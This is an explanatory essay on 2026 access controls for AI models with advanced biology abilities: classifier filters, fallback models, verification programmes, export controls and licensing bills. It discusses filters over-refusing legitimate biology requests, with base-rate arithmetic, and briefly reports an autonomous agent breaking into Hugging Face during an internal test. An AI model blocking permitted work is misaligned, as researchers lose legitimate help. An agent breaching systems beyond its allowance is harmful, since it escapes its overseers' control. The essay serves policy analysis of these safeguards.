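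Anthropic's assessment of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was more serious. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find anywhere else. The models have kept improving since then. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1% and its successor 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, which is useful in drug discovery.

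A company that calls its product dangerously capable is also advertising it, so the claim warrants some caution. But Anthropic acted on its finding in a way that annoyed paying customers, and a company interested only in publicity would have had easier ways to get it. There is no public trial of a 2026 model with real laboratory work and a comparison group.

There is also little public evidence about actual misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had found examples in which its systems could have been used towards developing biological weapons, a claim that The Korea Times notes met some scepticism. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* goes further, saying the company stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential weapons. Anthropic's more limited claim is safer to rely on, because a request that could help with a weapon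 may also be ordinary research, and an outsider can rarely tell which.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has filters that block most biology research. Only organizations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos.

The filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests and answers in restricted areas. Developers train them on examples based on written rules about what to allow. When a classifier flagged a request or answer in Fable 5, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, which answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

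Dual-use work is difficult for the classifier to categorize. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the components of a snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the microbe they are protecting against. Attackers can describe their work in the same terms, and Anthropic expects sophisticated ones to do so.

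The company therefore set a cautious boundary and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In its launch post, Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. The alternative was to delay the whole model until the filters improved, which Anthropic thought would have taken weeks or months. As a result, programmers and lawyers got the model sooner, but biologists could not use it for most work in their field.

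The filters seem to have little effect on work outside the restricted fields. On a general test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes gaps like this to tasks in which the safeguards intervened. But a researcher in a restricted field, such as a virologist, may be unable to use Fable for work at all.

Restricting the best model also works only for a while, because publicly available models catch up. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, got 82.6% on the protein design test with its safeguards off. It scored higher than Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that Anthropic had limited to a small set of vetted organizations. Anthropic therefore has to filter its cheaper models too.

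### Why filters block so many legitimate scientists

Even a good filter will mostly block innocent people if hardly anyone is planning harm. Suppose users send a model one million biology requests, and 20 of them come from people who want to make a weapon. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 2% of legitimate ones. (All these figures are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.)

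| | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 19 |
| Legitimate | 999,980 | About 20,000 |

The filter has done well by the usual measures, yet it has blocked more than 1,000 legitimate requests for every harmful one. If engineers reduced the false alarms by 85%, it would still block about 3,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 160 for each harmful one. The ratio is high mainly because misuse is rare, which better engineering cannot change.

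Small error rates add up for an individual researcher. Someone who sends 50 requests a day, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block that day. In practice the errors would be spread unevenly across fields, so a virologist might be wrongly blocked every hour while an ecologist goes months without a problem.

Verification helps because it uses information that the request does not contain. If known scientists sent 900,000 of the legitimate requests and the company stopped filtering those requests, the number of wrongful blocks would fall from 20,000 to 2,000. But any harmful request from a vetted user would also get through. The benefit therefore depends on how well the company can verify users' identities and intentions, and intentions are much harder to verify.

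### How far block rates fell in 2026

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier. To do so, it rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and then prepared new training data. In Anthropic's own testing, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* had described the earlier policy as accepting a large number of false positives.

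Most of the benefit went to people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and to doctors and nurses seeking help with clinical tasks. Professional researchers gained much less. Fable still handed off requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

The 85% cut in false positives is easy to misread because Anthropic counts only blocked requests that fall outside the area it wants to restrict. A vaccine researcher's legitimate question about a virus falls inside that area, so the classifier is meant to block it. The figure also doesn't show how many requests the filter still blocks, because Anthropic measured the cut against a launch policy that blocked nearly everything.

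Later in August, Anthropic was offering scientists up to $50,000 in credits per project, but its *Expanding support for scientists* said that those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models. The company had just enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, which it was building with the US government.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

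That programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026. Approved life science professionals can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet (a smaller Claude model) with looser biology safeguards. Because some safeguards remain, Anthropic does not rely entirely on its judgement of the applicant.

A team can get a one-year approval for its general work, but a project with higher risks needs its own approval, which lasts six months. The select agent rules likewise separate a laboratory's registration from permission for a restricted experiment. Short approvals make sense for AI because the model a team uses at the end of its approval may be far more capable than the one it applied for.

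Besides vetting users, Anthropic monitors how they use its models. By default, it keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. Drug companies may not want an outside firm to hold their unpublished research, so Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on data kept in the customer's own storage. Until that system is ready, some cybersecurity customers can keep existing agreements that Anthropic will store none of their data, but the company does not mention the same exception for life scientists.

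Monitoring can reveal warning signs that vetting misses. If an approved plant biologist suddenly asked many questions about a human virus, reviewers who knew her stated research would probably notice. Monitoring is less useful against a virologist whose dangerous questions resemble her normal ones, and she is also the person most likely to have the manual skills that the novices in the 2025 trial lacked. Bruce Ivins, the Army's anthrax researcher, had similar expertise in his own field and would probably have seemed an excellent applicant.

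Anthropic's page on Mythos does not describe a way to appeal a refused application, whereas scientists who fail the FBI check for select agents can appeal. Being refused by an AI company is less serious than failing the FBI check, because the applicant can still do the research and try another company's model. Refusals could matter more if the best models become as necessary to biology as DNA sequencing is now.

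Anthropic may also have a conflict of interest. According to The Korea Times, it bought a biotechnology firm, Coefficient Bio, for about $400 million in stock, and it wants to find treatments for rare diseases. Some organizations applying for Mythos may be working on the same diseases. Nobody has accused Anthropic of favouring its own projects, and it says it focuses on work other companies would not find profitable. Still, it is unusual for a company that controls access to be able to compete with its applicants and also read their questions. An outside reviewer could reduce the concern, and the government's involvement may already help.

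### OpenAI's trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has several routes to access, which differ in the model offered and in who can apply. Under the broadest, vetted organizations can use its general models for legitimate biological work. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for extra information about their organization and planned work.

OpenAI says it offers its most capable biological tools through GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences research. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* that the model became available to eligible organizations worldwide in June 2026. The update improved its performance in medicinal chemistry, quantitative biology and solving problems at the laboratory bench. The last of these is close to what the novices in the 2025 trial most needed.

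An organization needs one of OpenAI's business agreements to apply for GPT-Rosalind, and only users approved by OpenAI may use it. Buying a subscription is not enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Laboratories at US universities have their own plan with separate checks. A laboratory that wants to build the model into its own software must also pass an eligibility review, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind*.

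| Programme | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations | General models for biological work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Organizations with a business agreement; US university laboratories through a separate plan | A specialized life sciences model |
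| OpenAI: Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* states that the company considers an institution's governance and its biosafety and security controls when deciding whether to grant access. It also acknowledges that OpenAI's standard safeguards can hinder researchers with beneficial aims. The programme assesses the laboratory as well as the people in it, which seems sensible because a careful scientist can still cause an accident in a building with poor containment.

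OpenAI judges applications for GPT-Rosalind partly on whether the organization does legitimate scientific research. An organization that it turns down may be eligible later, according to OpenAI's *Request access*, but this protects applicants less than an appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

OpenAI also wants people who defend against biological threats to get these abilities early. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme for trusted developers of biodefence and pandemic preparedness tools, and wider access for selected public health and biodefence partners in the US and allied governments. This is a reasonable use of restricted access, because vaccines and detection systems take time to build and defenders need a head start. But it leaves out health agencies in countries that are not US allies, where the next outbreak may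 well begin.

Both companies write the criteria for their own programmes, judge the applicants and can change the terms. A scientist who works with both has to qualify separately with each, much as hospitals did with the makers of CAR-T therapies.

### The "Fable ban" of June 2026

The US government briefly restricted who could use these models, apparently because of concerns about cybersecurity rather than biology. In June 2026, within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it imposed export controls that, according to DIGIT, required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The "Fable ban" most likely refers to these controls.

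Although the order covered only some users, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from everyone because it had no immediate way to verify who its users were (Techzine, *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*). The company first announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and later that it had restored the model for a set of US organizations with the government's approval. The government then lifted the controls, and both models were available again by early July (HLTH, 2026).

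The ban therefore restricted access by nationality, regardless of what people wanted to know. It was also separate from Fable's biology filters, which Anthropic had chosen to apply itself. The broad version of those filters was still in place when the model returned.

The episode is a warning for anyone who wants to restrict biological capabilities to approved people, because a rule about users works only if the company already knows who they are. Checking consumers' identities reduces their privacy, since it can involve storing a passport scan, a photograph or a digital template of their face. Techzine reported that Anthropic's revised policy on such checks did not apply to business customers. This exclusion is a smaller gap for biology than it may seem, because Mythos goes only to organizations that have applied for it.

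### Letting universities vouch for users

An AI company is not well placed to judge whether a stranger is a real scientist. *Know Your Scientist*, a 2026 proposal for specialized tools such as those that design proteins, would give much of this work to research institutions. It borrows from the rules that require banks to check their customers. A university would vouch for its researchers and take responsibility for vetting them. The tool's operator would then compare users' designs with known dangerous sequences and watch for behaviour that did not fit their declared research.

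The main argument for the proposal is that filters are particularly weak in this field. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so software may not recognize a dangerous design that is unlike anything known. But a university knows whom it employs, what they work on and whether its biosafety committee has approved the project. It could start using that knowledge without a new law.

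An institution's guarantee works only if somebody checks that it is real, so a company would need to contact the institution directly. Nobody checked Larry Wayne Harris's letterhead or He Jiankui's ethics approval in time. Universities also have reasons to vouch for their scientists, because they want them to have the best tools and a refusal could start a dispute with a valuable professor. They would probably vet scientists more carefully if the whole institution could lose access over a bad guarantee, although that would punish many people for one person's conduct.

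NTI's framework for managed access, which also covers specialized biological tools, puts more emphasis on the tool itself. Access depends on the tool's risk as well as the user's identity and purpose. A tool that could do little harm can stay open to everyone, and the developer can reserve careful checks for the few tools that need them. This would spare most biologists any paperwork, but somebody has to assess each tool, and the assessment may change when a developer releases a better version.

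The main weakness of a system of university guarantees is that it unfairly disadvantages new companies, independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries, as also happens with DNA orders and pathogen data. These applicants could be as trustworthy as researchers at Stanford, but checking them would take longer, and an AI company that loses little by refusing them has no strong reason to try.

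## Which laboratory controls could work for AI

Anthropic and OpenAI set the rules for their own access programmes for biologists, and either company could change them at any time. In December 2023, well before those programmes existed, Anderson-Samways and Acharya published a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) on whether governments should license AI developers much as the US licenses laboratories that hold select agents. It remains the strongest published case for borrowing controls from biology.

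Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend licensing the development of powerful models as well as their release. Governments rarely license the development of other products. One of the former CDC officials they interviewed pointed out that a car or a financial product does its damage once customers have it, whereas a laboratory studying plague has the dangerous bacterium from the first day. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think a powerful AI model is more like the plague bacterium, because someone could steal or leak it while its developer is still working on it. More speculatively, they add that a model might acquire harmful goals during training. They would license only the riskiest models, partly to avoid entrenching the leading companies.

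They also want the government to employ its own expert inspectors. The Federal Select Agent Program does not delegate inspections to private auditors, and they found its inspectors mostly competent, though in need of more training and outside scientific advice. They doubted that an AI regulator could recruit inspectors as easily. Public money pays for much of biology, so an inspector's salary is not far below what many biologists earn elsewhere. AI companies, however, pay far more than government agencies.

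Inspectors would work partly from fixed checklists and partly by assessing the risk of each case, as Canadian inspectors do with pathogens. A checklist lets an inspector clear harmless systems quickly, and it catches steps that even experts forget. But a developer that knows the test questions can train its model on them, so Anderson-Samways and Acharya would keep the questions secret and change them often. Risk assessment can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but one interviewee said that CDC's leaders doubted they had the expertise for it and feared liability if they misjudged a risk. Where experts disagree too much to estimate the danger, the study suggests slowing or pausing AI development.

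The evidence for these recommendations is fairly thin. It includes interviews with only three former officials, two of whom also checked the draft. Anderson-Samways and Acharya acknowledge that AI experts already favoured some of these ideas, and that the select agent rules only offer a model for them. Their evidence that a government can license research is stronger than their evidence that licensing prevents disasters.

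### What has changed since 2023

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, licensing was taken seriously in 2023, when even OpenAI called for it. The US government then turned against regulating AI, and the debate moved to the milder idea of requiring companies to publish their safety plans. By late 2026, several members of Congress again wanted to require government approval.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya predicted that strict rules might have to wait for a "warning shot", since Congress acted on select agents only after Larry Wayne Harris's plague order and the anthrax letters. The warning came from a computer security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced a bill to let the Department of Homeland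 Security shut down AI systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The gain-of-function policy of July 2026 is the kind of risk-based rule that Anderson-Samways and Acharya wanted, though it covers only federally funded work. The policy's review board missed its October deadline, which supports their warning that such systems are hard to build.

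### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy containing AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on biology's four biosafety levels. More capable models would need stricter safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft and better filters on dangerous requests. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the company has measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic first applied the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4.

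In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy allows it to keep developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released one that is as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic cited the speed of AI progress and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

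Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards still apply, and that the company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to approve the outside reviewers of those reports. But Anthropic still writes the thresholds, and it updated the one for novel biological and chemical weapons in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

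Biosafety levels are officially only advice, but funders and regulators make them binding, and laboratories do not write their own. No US laboratory may move its Ebola research to an open bench because a rival has done so. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, though, because a second dangerous model adds less risk if malicious users can already get the first, whereas a second careless Ebola laboratory adds its own chance of an escape. The argument is much weaker when the competitor's model has good safeguards, since the second model might then be the first that an attacker can use.

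### Weights can be copied

Revoking permission and collecting stocks, two controls used for laboratories, can't be applied to an AI model once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, have been published. A laboratory that loses its registration must stop using its select agents at once, and WHO could collect most of the world's smallpox stocks because only dozens of laboratories had them. But anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and no court or regulator could now retrieve every copy.

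Bacteria also copy themselves, and laboratories still restrict access to them. Before release, a developer can keep a model's weights on guarded computers, vet the staff who can reach them and test what the model can do. A model that stays on its developer's servers is also easier to recall than a bacterium held in 200 laboratories, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. During the export control dispute of June 2026, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide.

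Secure storage, staff vetting and review before release also make sense for AI, but inventories, transfer permits and recalls stop working once someone has published a model's weights. A regulator would have to treat open release as a separate and irreversible decision, much as the US biosecurity board treated publication of the H5N1 papers.

Critics reply that keeping one model closed achieves little if another developer will soon publish something similar. The objection is serious, particularly for a rule that applies in only one country. The best answer resembles Yassif's argument about virus data, that most of what is worth protecting does not exist yet. A year's delay before a new ability becomes freely available could also greatly help people developing vaccines or improving DNA screening.

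### A general model has no list of dangerous parts

The select agent list names 63 agents and toxins, but a general AI model has no separate anthrax file that its developer could restrict. What it learned about anthrax is mixed with what it learned about harmless bacteria, such as those used to make yoghurt. Knowledge that helps someone grow a vaccine strain can also help an attacker.

Legislators have mostly used measures of size instead of a list of dangers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This definition is clear, but it has nothing to do with biology. ESM3, the protein model whose developers left out viral data, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. A specialized model trained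 on the most dangerous virus data could easily fall outside a rule written for large general models.

A regulator could instead test what a model can do, just as the gain-of-function policy is based on what an experiment might produce. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, combines several tests of biological skill into one score, the Bio Capabilities Index, and finds that scores have risen clearly over successive generations of models. It expects dangerous ability to emerge gradually, with no single obvious threshold for a regulator to use.

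A reader who commented on SecureBio's article asked how a higher test score proves that a non-expert would be more dangerous in a real laboratory. In the 2025 trial with novices, AI models could explain a lot of biology, but the people using them rarely completed the core tasks. A regulator that relied on written tests alone might restrict a model too early or misjudge which kind of user it helps most. Laboratory trials would give better evidence, but each takes months, and the models tested are out of date by the time the results appear.

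Case-by-case review can carry over from biology to AI, including Canada's requirement that researchers plan for risks nobody has listed. A fixed list cannot replace this review for a general-purpose model, but it can help inspectors choose which models to examine and which abilities to test first.

### More than a billion people use AI

The select agent programme granted 4,210 approvals in 2024. At that rate, checking a billion AI users would take about 240,000 years, even if no approvals expired. Checking most of them would also be pointless, because they only want help with tasks like emails or homework.

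But a regulator could license the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, far fewer than the 230 institutions registered for select agents. A government could keep inspectors at five companies year-round. Covering only those companies would leave out many smaller developers, including some that build specialized biological models, so licensing would not replace other controls.

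Few users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and companies can verify those who do. SecureBio wants a national standard that makes AI models' advanced biological abilities unavailable to unverified users by default. Institutional licences would thus carry over to AI developers, and individual approval would carry over to biologists who want the restricted abilities and employees who can access the model weights.

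Committee review of every project would not work for AI, because no committee could read millions of ordinary requests. Filters have to screen them instead, even though they wrongly block many requests. Mistakes are also more serious when there are few gatekeepers, because one developer's faulty filter may expose a capability to all its customers at once, while a faulty laboratory lock exposes only that laboratory's collection.

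### Private money pays for most frontier AI

Funding conditions, such as the NIH Guidelines and the gain-of-function policy, work because universities depend on grants. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. The June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have given the government's AI testing centre $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill's strictest category covers companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, and research grants are unlikely to change how such companies behave.

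The government has some influence as a customer. SecureBio proposes that the government require independent biological tests of every model it buys or deploys. But a buyer can also demand fewer restrictions. The Indian Express reported that in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but an agency could use the same pressure to loosen limits on biology.

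SecureBio also proposes legal protection for developers that submit to testing and address the risks it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, as the way to give a developer's other obligations consequences. The two positions are compatible if the protection is narrow, but a company's lawyers would certainly press for broad protection.

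Funding conditions would still influence academic groups that build biological models with federal grants. The select agent law is the useful precedent for the large companies, because it applies regardless of who funds the work and carries fines and prison sentences.

### Capabilities change faster than rules

The latest revision of the select agent list took nearly five years. AI companies release new models every few months, so a law that named particular tests could be obsolete before it took effect.

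Andrew Freedman, who runs a group called Fathom, argues in a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act (Capitol Releases) that Congress should avoid writing detailed rules and let competing private verifiers keep up with the technology. Verifiers could probably update a test faster than an agency could revise a regulation. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, one that asks difficult questions may lose business, much as careful DNA suppliers can lose orders to careless ones.

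Some biological rules already work quickly because they don't depend on a forecast. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The scientists at Asilomar began with strict precautions, which NIH relaxed as evidence came in. Approvals that expire after a few months have a similar advantage because each renewal is a chance to check what the newest AI model can do.

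A pause is another option. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined possible legislation, including a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He opposes a complete halt, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

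Stop-and-report duties, short-term approvals and temporary pauses could all work for AI. A list reviewed every two years or a policy reviewed every four probably could not.

### Company checks and government approval

The US government's formal arrangements for frontier models are still voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invited companies to give agencies early access to their most capable systems for up to 30 days, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finished a testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

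Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

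President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff thinks that is not enough, because a company that spends time on safety may fall behind one that does not (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). Anthropic's policy change in February is good evidence for his view, since the company pointed to what competitors might release.

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

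| Arrangement | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company, sometimes with outside testers | The company | Voluntary |
| White House accord | An internal team and an external auditor | The company | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organizations | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The government, which must approve each advanced model | Licence |
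| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Binding standards, civil penalties and liability |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to the select agent programme and to what Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommended. Government staff would test a model both before a company used it internally and before the company sold it. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, would require a government licence but leave the testing to outside organizations. Their role would resemble that of accreditors in CAR-T therapy, except that the government would make the final decision.

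Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, said the bill would also give the government emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Those powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. The bill would let regulators limit how fast a company's models improve, and no rule in biology goes that far. It is also the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer.

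The three bills appear to concentrate on whether a model is safe enough to release, while the companies' verification programmes decide which scientists may use its restricted abilities. Even under the bills, a virologist whom Anthropic turned down might therefore have nobody else to appeal to. The select agent rules cover both kinds of decision, requiring the laboratory to register and each person to undergo an FBI check.

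Companies have advantages in running the checks because they see how people use their models and can act quickly. Anthropic retrained Fable's biology filter within roughly two months, while the revised DNA framework came more than a year late. It would be sensible for the government to set the standard for access and hear appeals, and for companies to run the daily checks.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring government approval before release would work only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the staff and tools to examine every new frontier model. An understaffed centre would either delay harmless models or approve models without examining them properly. Because there are so few developers, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

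### Concentrated power and exclusion

Licensing would give a government power over a very valuable industry, which it could use to punish a company it disliked. This fear is reasonable, but the government forced Fable offline in June without a licensing law. SecureBio reports that officials conveyed their concerns through back-channel talks. A law with written criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might give officials less discretion than improvised orders do.

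Another objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, compares the FRONTIER Act to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A new company may run out of money while waiting for an assessor, but a rich one can afford the delay. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI's lobbyists support some of the bill's provisions.

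Supporters can reply that the version introduced in July required ongoing assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending. It also directed Congress's auditor to check every year whether there were enough assessors. Evidence from biology is somewhat encouraging too, since select agent research did not become concentrated in a few large centres after 2002. But universities rarely drive each other out of business, so this is limited reassurance about AI companies.

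Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed curbing corporate power by requiring any AI company worth at least $1 billion to get Congress's approval to operate and barring it from owning a pharmaceutical business (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The ownership ban might prevent conflicts of interest like the one at Anthropic, which develops treatments while vetting other drug researchers. But the approval requirement would make each large company's survival a political decision, which fits poorly with the goal of dispersing power.

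Independent researchers and scientists in poorer countries could lose more from restrictions on AI than from rules on pathogens, because many of them could afford a subscription to a model that does the work of an experienced colleague, but few could build a BSL-4 laboratory even if the rules allowed it. If they cannot get verified, some will turn to open-weight models with weaker safeguards and no monitoring. The restriction would then slow legitimate science and make misuse harder to detect.

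Tiered access reduces this problem by leaving most biology open to everyone. Deadlines, appeals and help for applicants who don't belong to a famous institution would reduce it further, though they cost money that a company has little reason to spend. None of them would help a scientist excluded because of nationality, as foreign users were in June.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Some critics would put much more of the effort into surviving an attack. Gigi Gronvall would rather spend on vaccines and hospitals than on DNA screening. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more generally in 2025 that attempts to stop AI capabilities from spreading are likely to fail and will concentrate power in the meantime. They said governments should strengthen society's defences instead.

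Resilience measures such as clean indoor air, disease surveillance and fast vaccine production work against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. They don't require anyone to decide which scientists are trustworthy, and they still work after someone has published a model's weights. They can also protect people in countries whose researchers would struggle to get verified, provided rich countries share the results.

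The main difficulty is that defences against a pathogen take longer to prepare than software fixes. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so when Anthropic gave selected companies and agencies early access to its Mythos model, they could repair their systems before others had the same tool. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute, and a pathogen spreads in the meantime. SecureBio describes biological risks as self-replicating and says they favour attackers over defenders. Restrictions can give defenders more time, and better defences reduce the harm when a restriction fails, so a government has good reason to fund both.

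SecureBio proposes preparing before a crisis. It describes the early access to Mythos as an "ad hoc success" that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly, and the restrictions on Fable as an example of what happens when officials have no process. Before a model with comparable biological abilities appears, SecureBio wants proper access to frontier models for independent evaluators, standard tests whose results can be compared across models, and verification by default for advanced biology.

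SecureBio develops tests of this kind, so it would probably benefit if governments took its advice. It concedes that better tests would not settle some of the hardest decisions, including who may declare that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold and what should happen next. But the preparations cost little compared with a pandemic, and most would be useful even if the danger grew more slowly than SecureBio expects. Health agencies could use the same test results to decide which vaccines and diagnostic tests to develop first.
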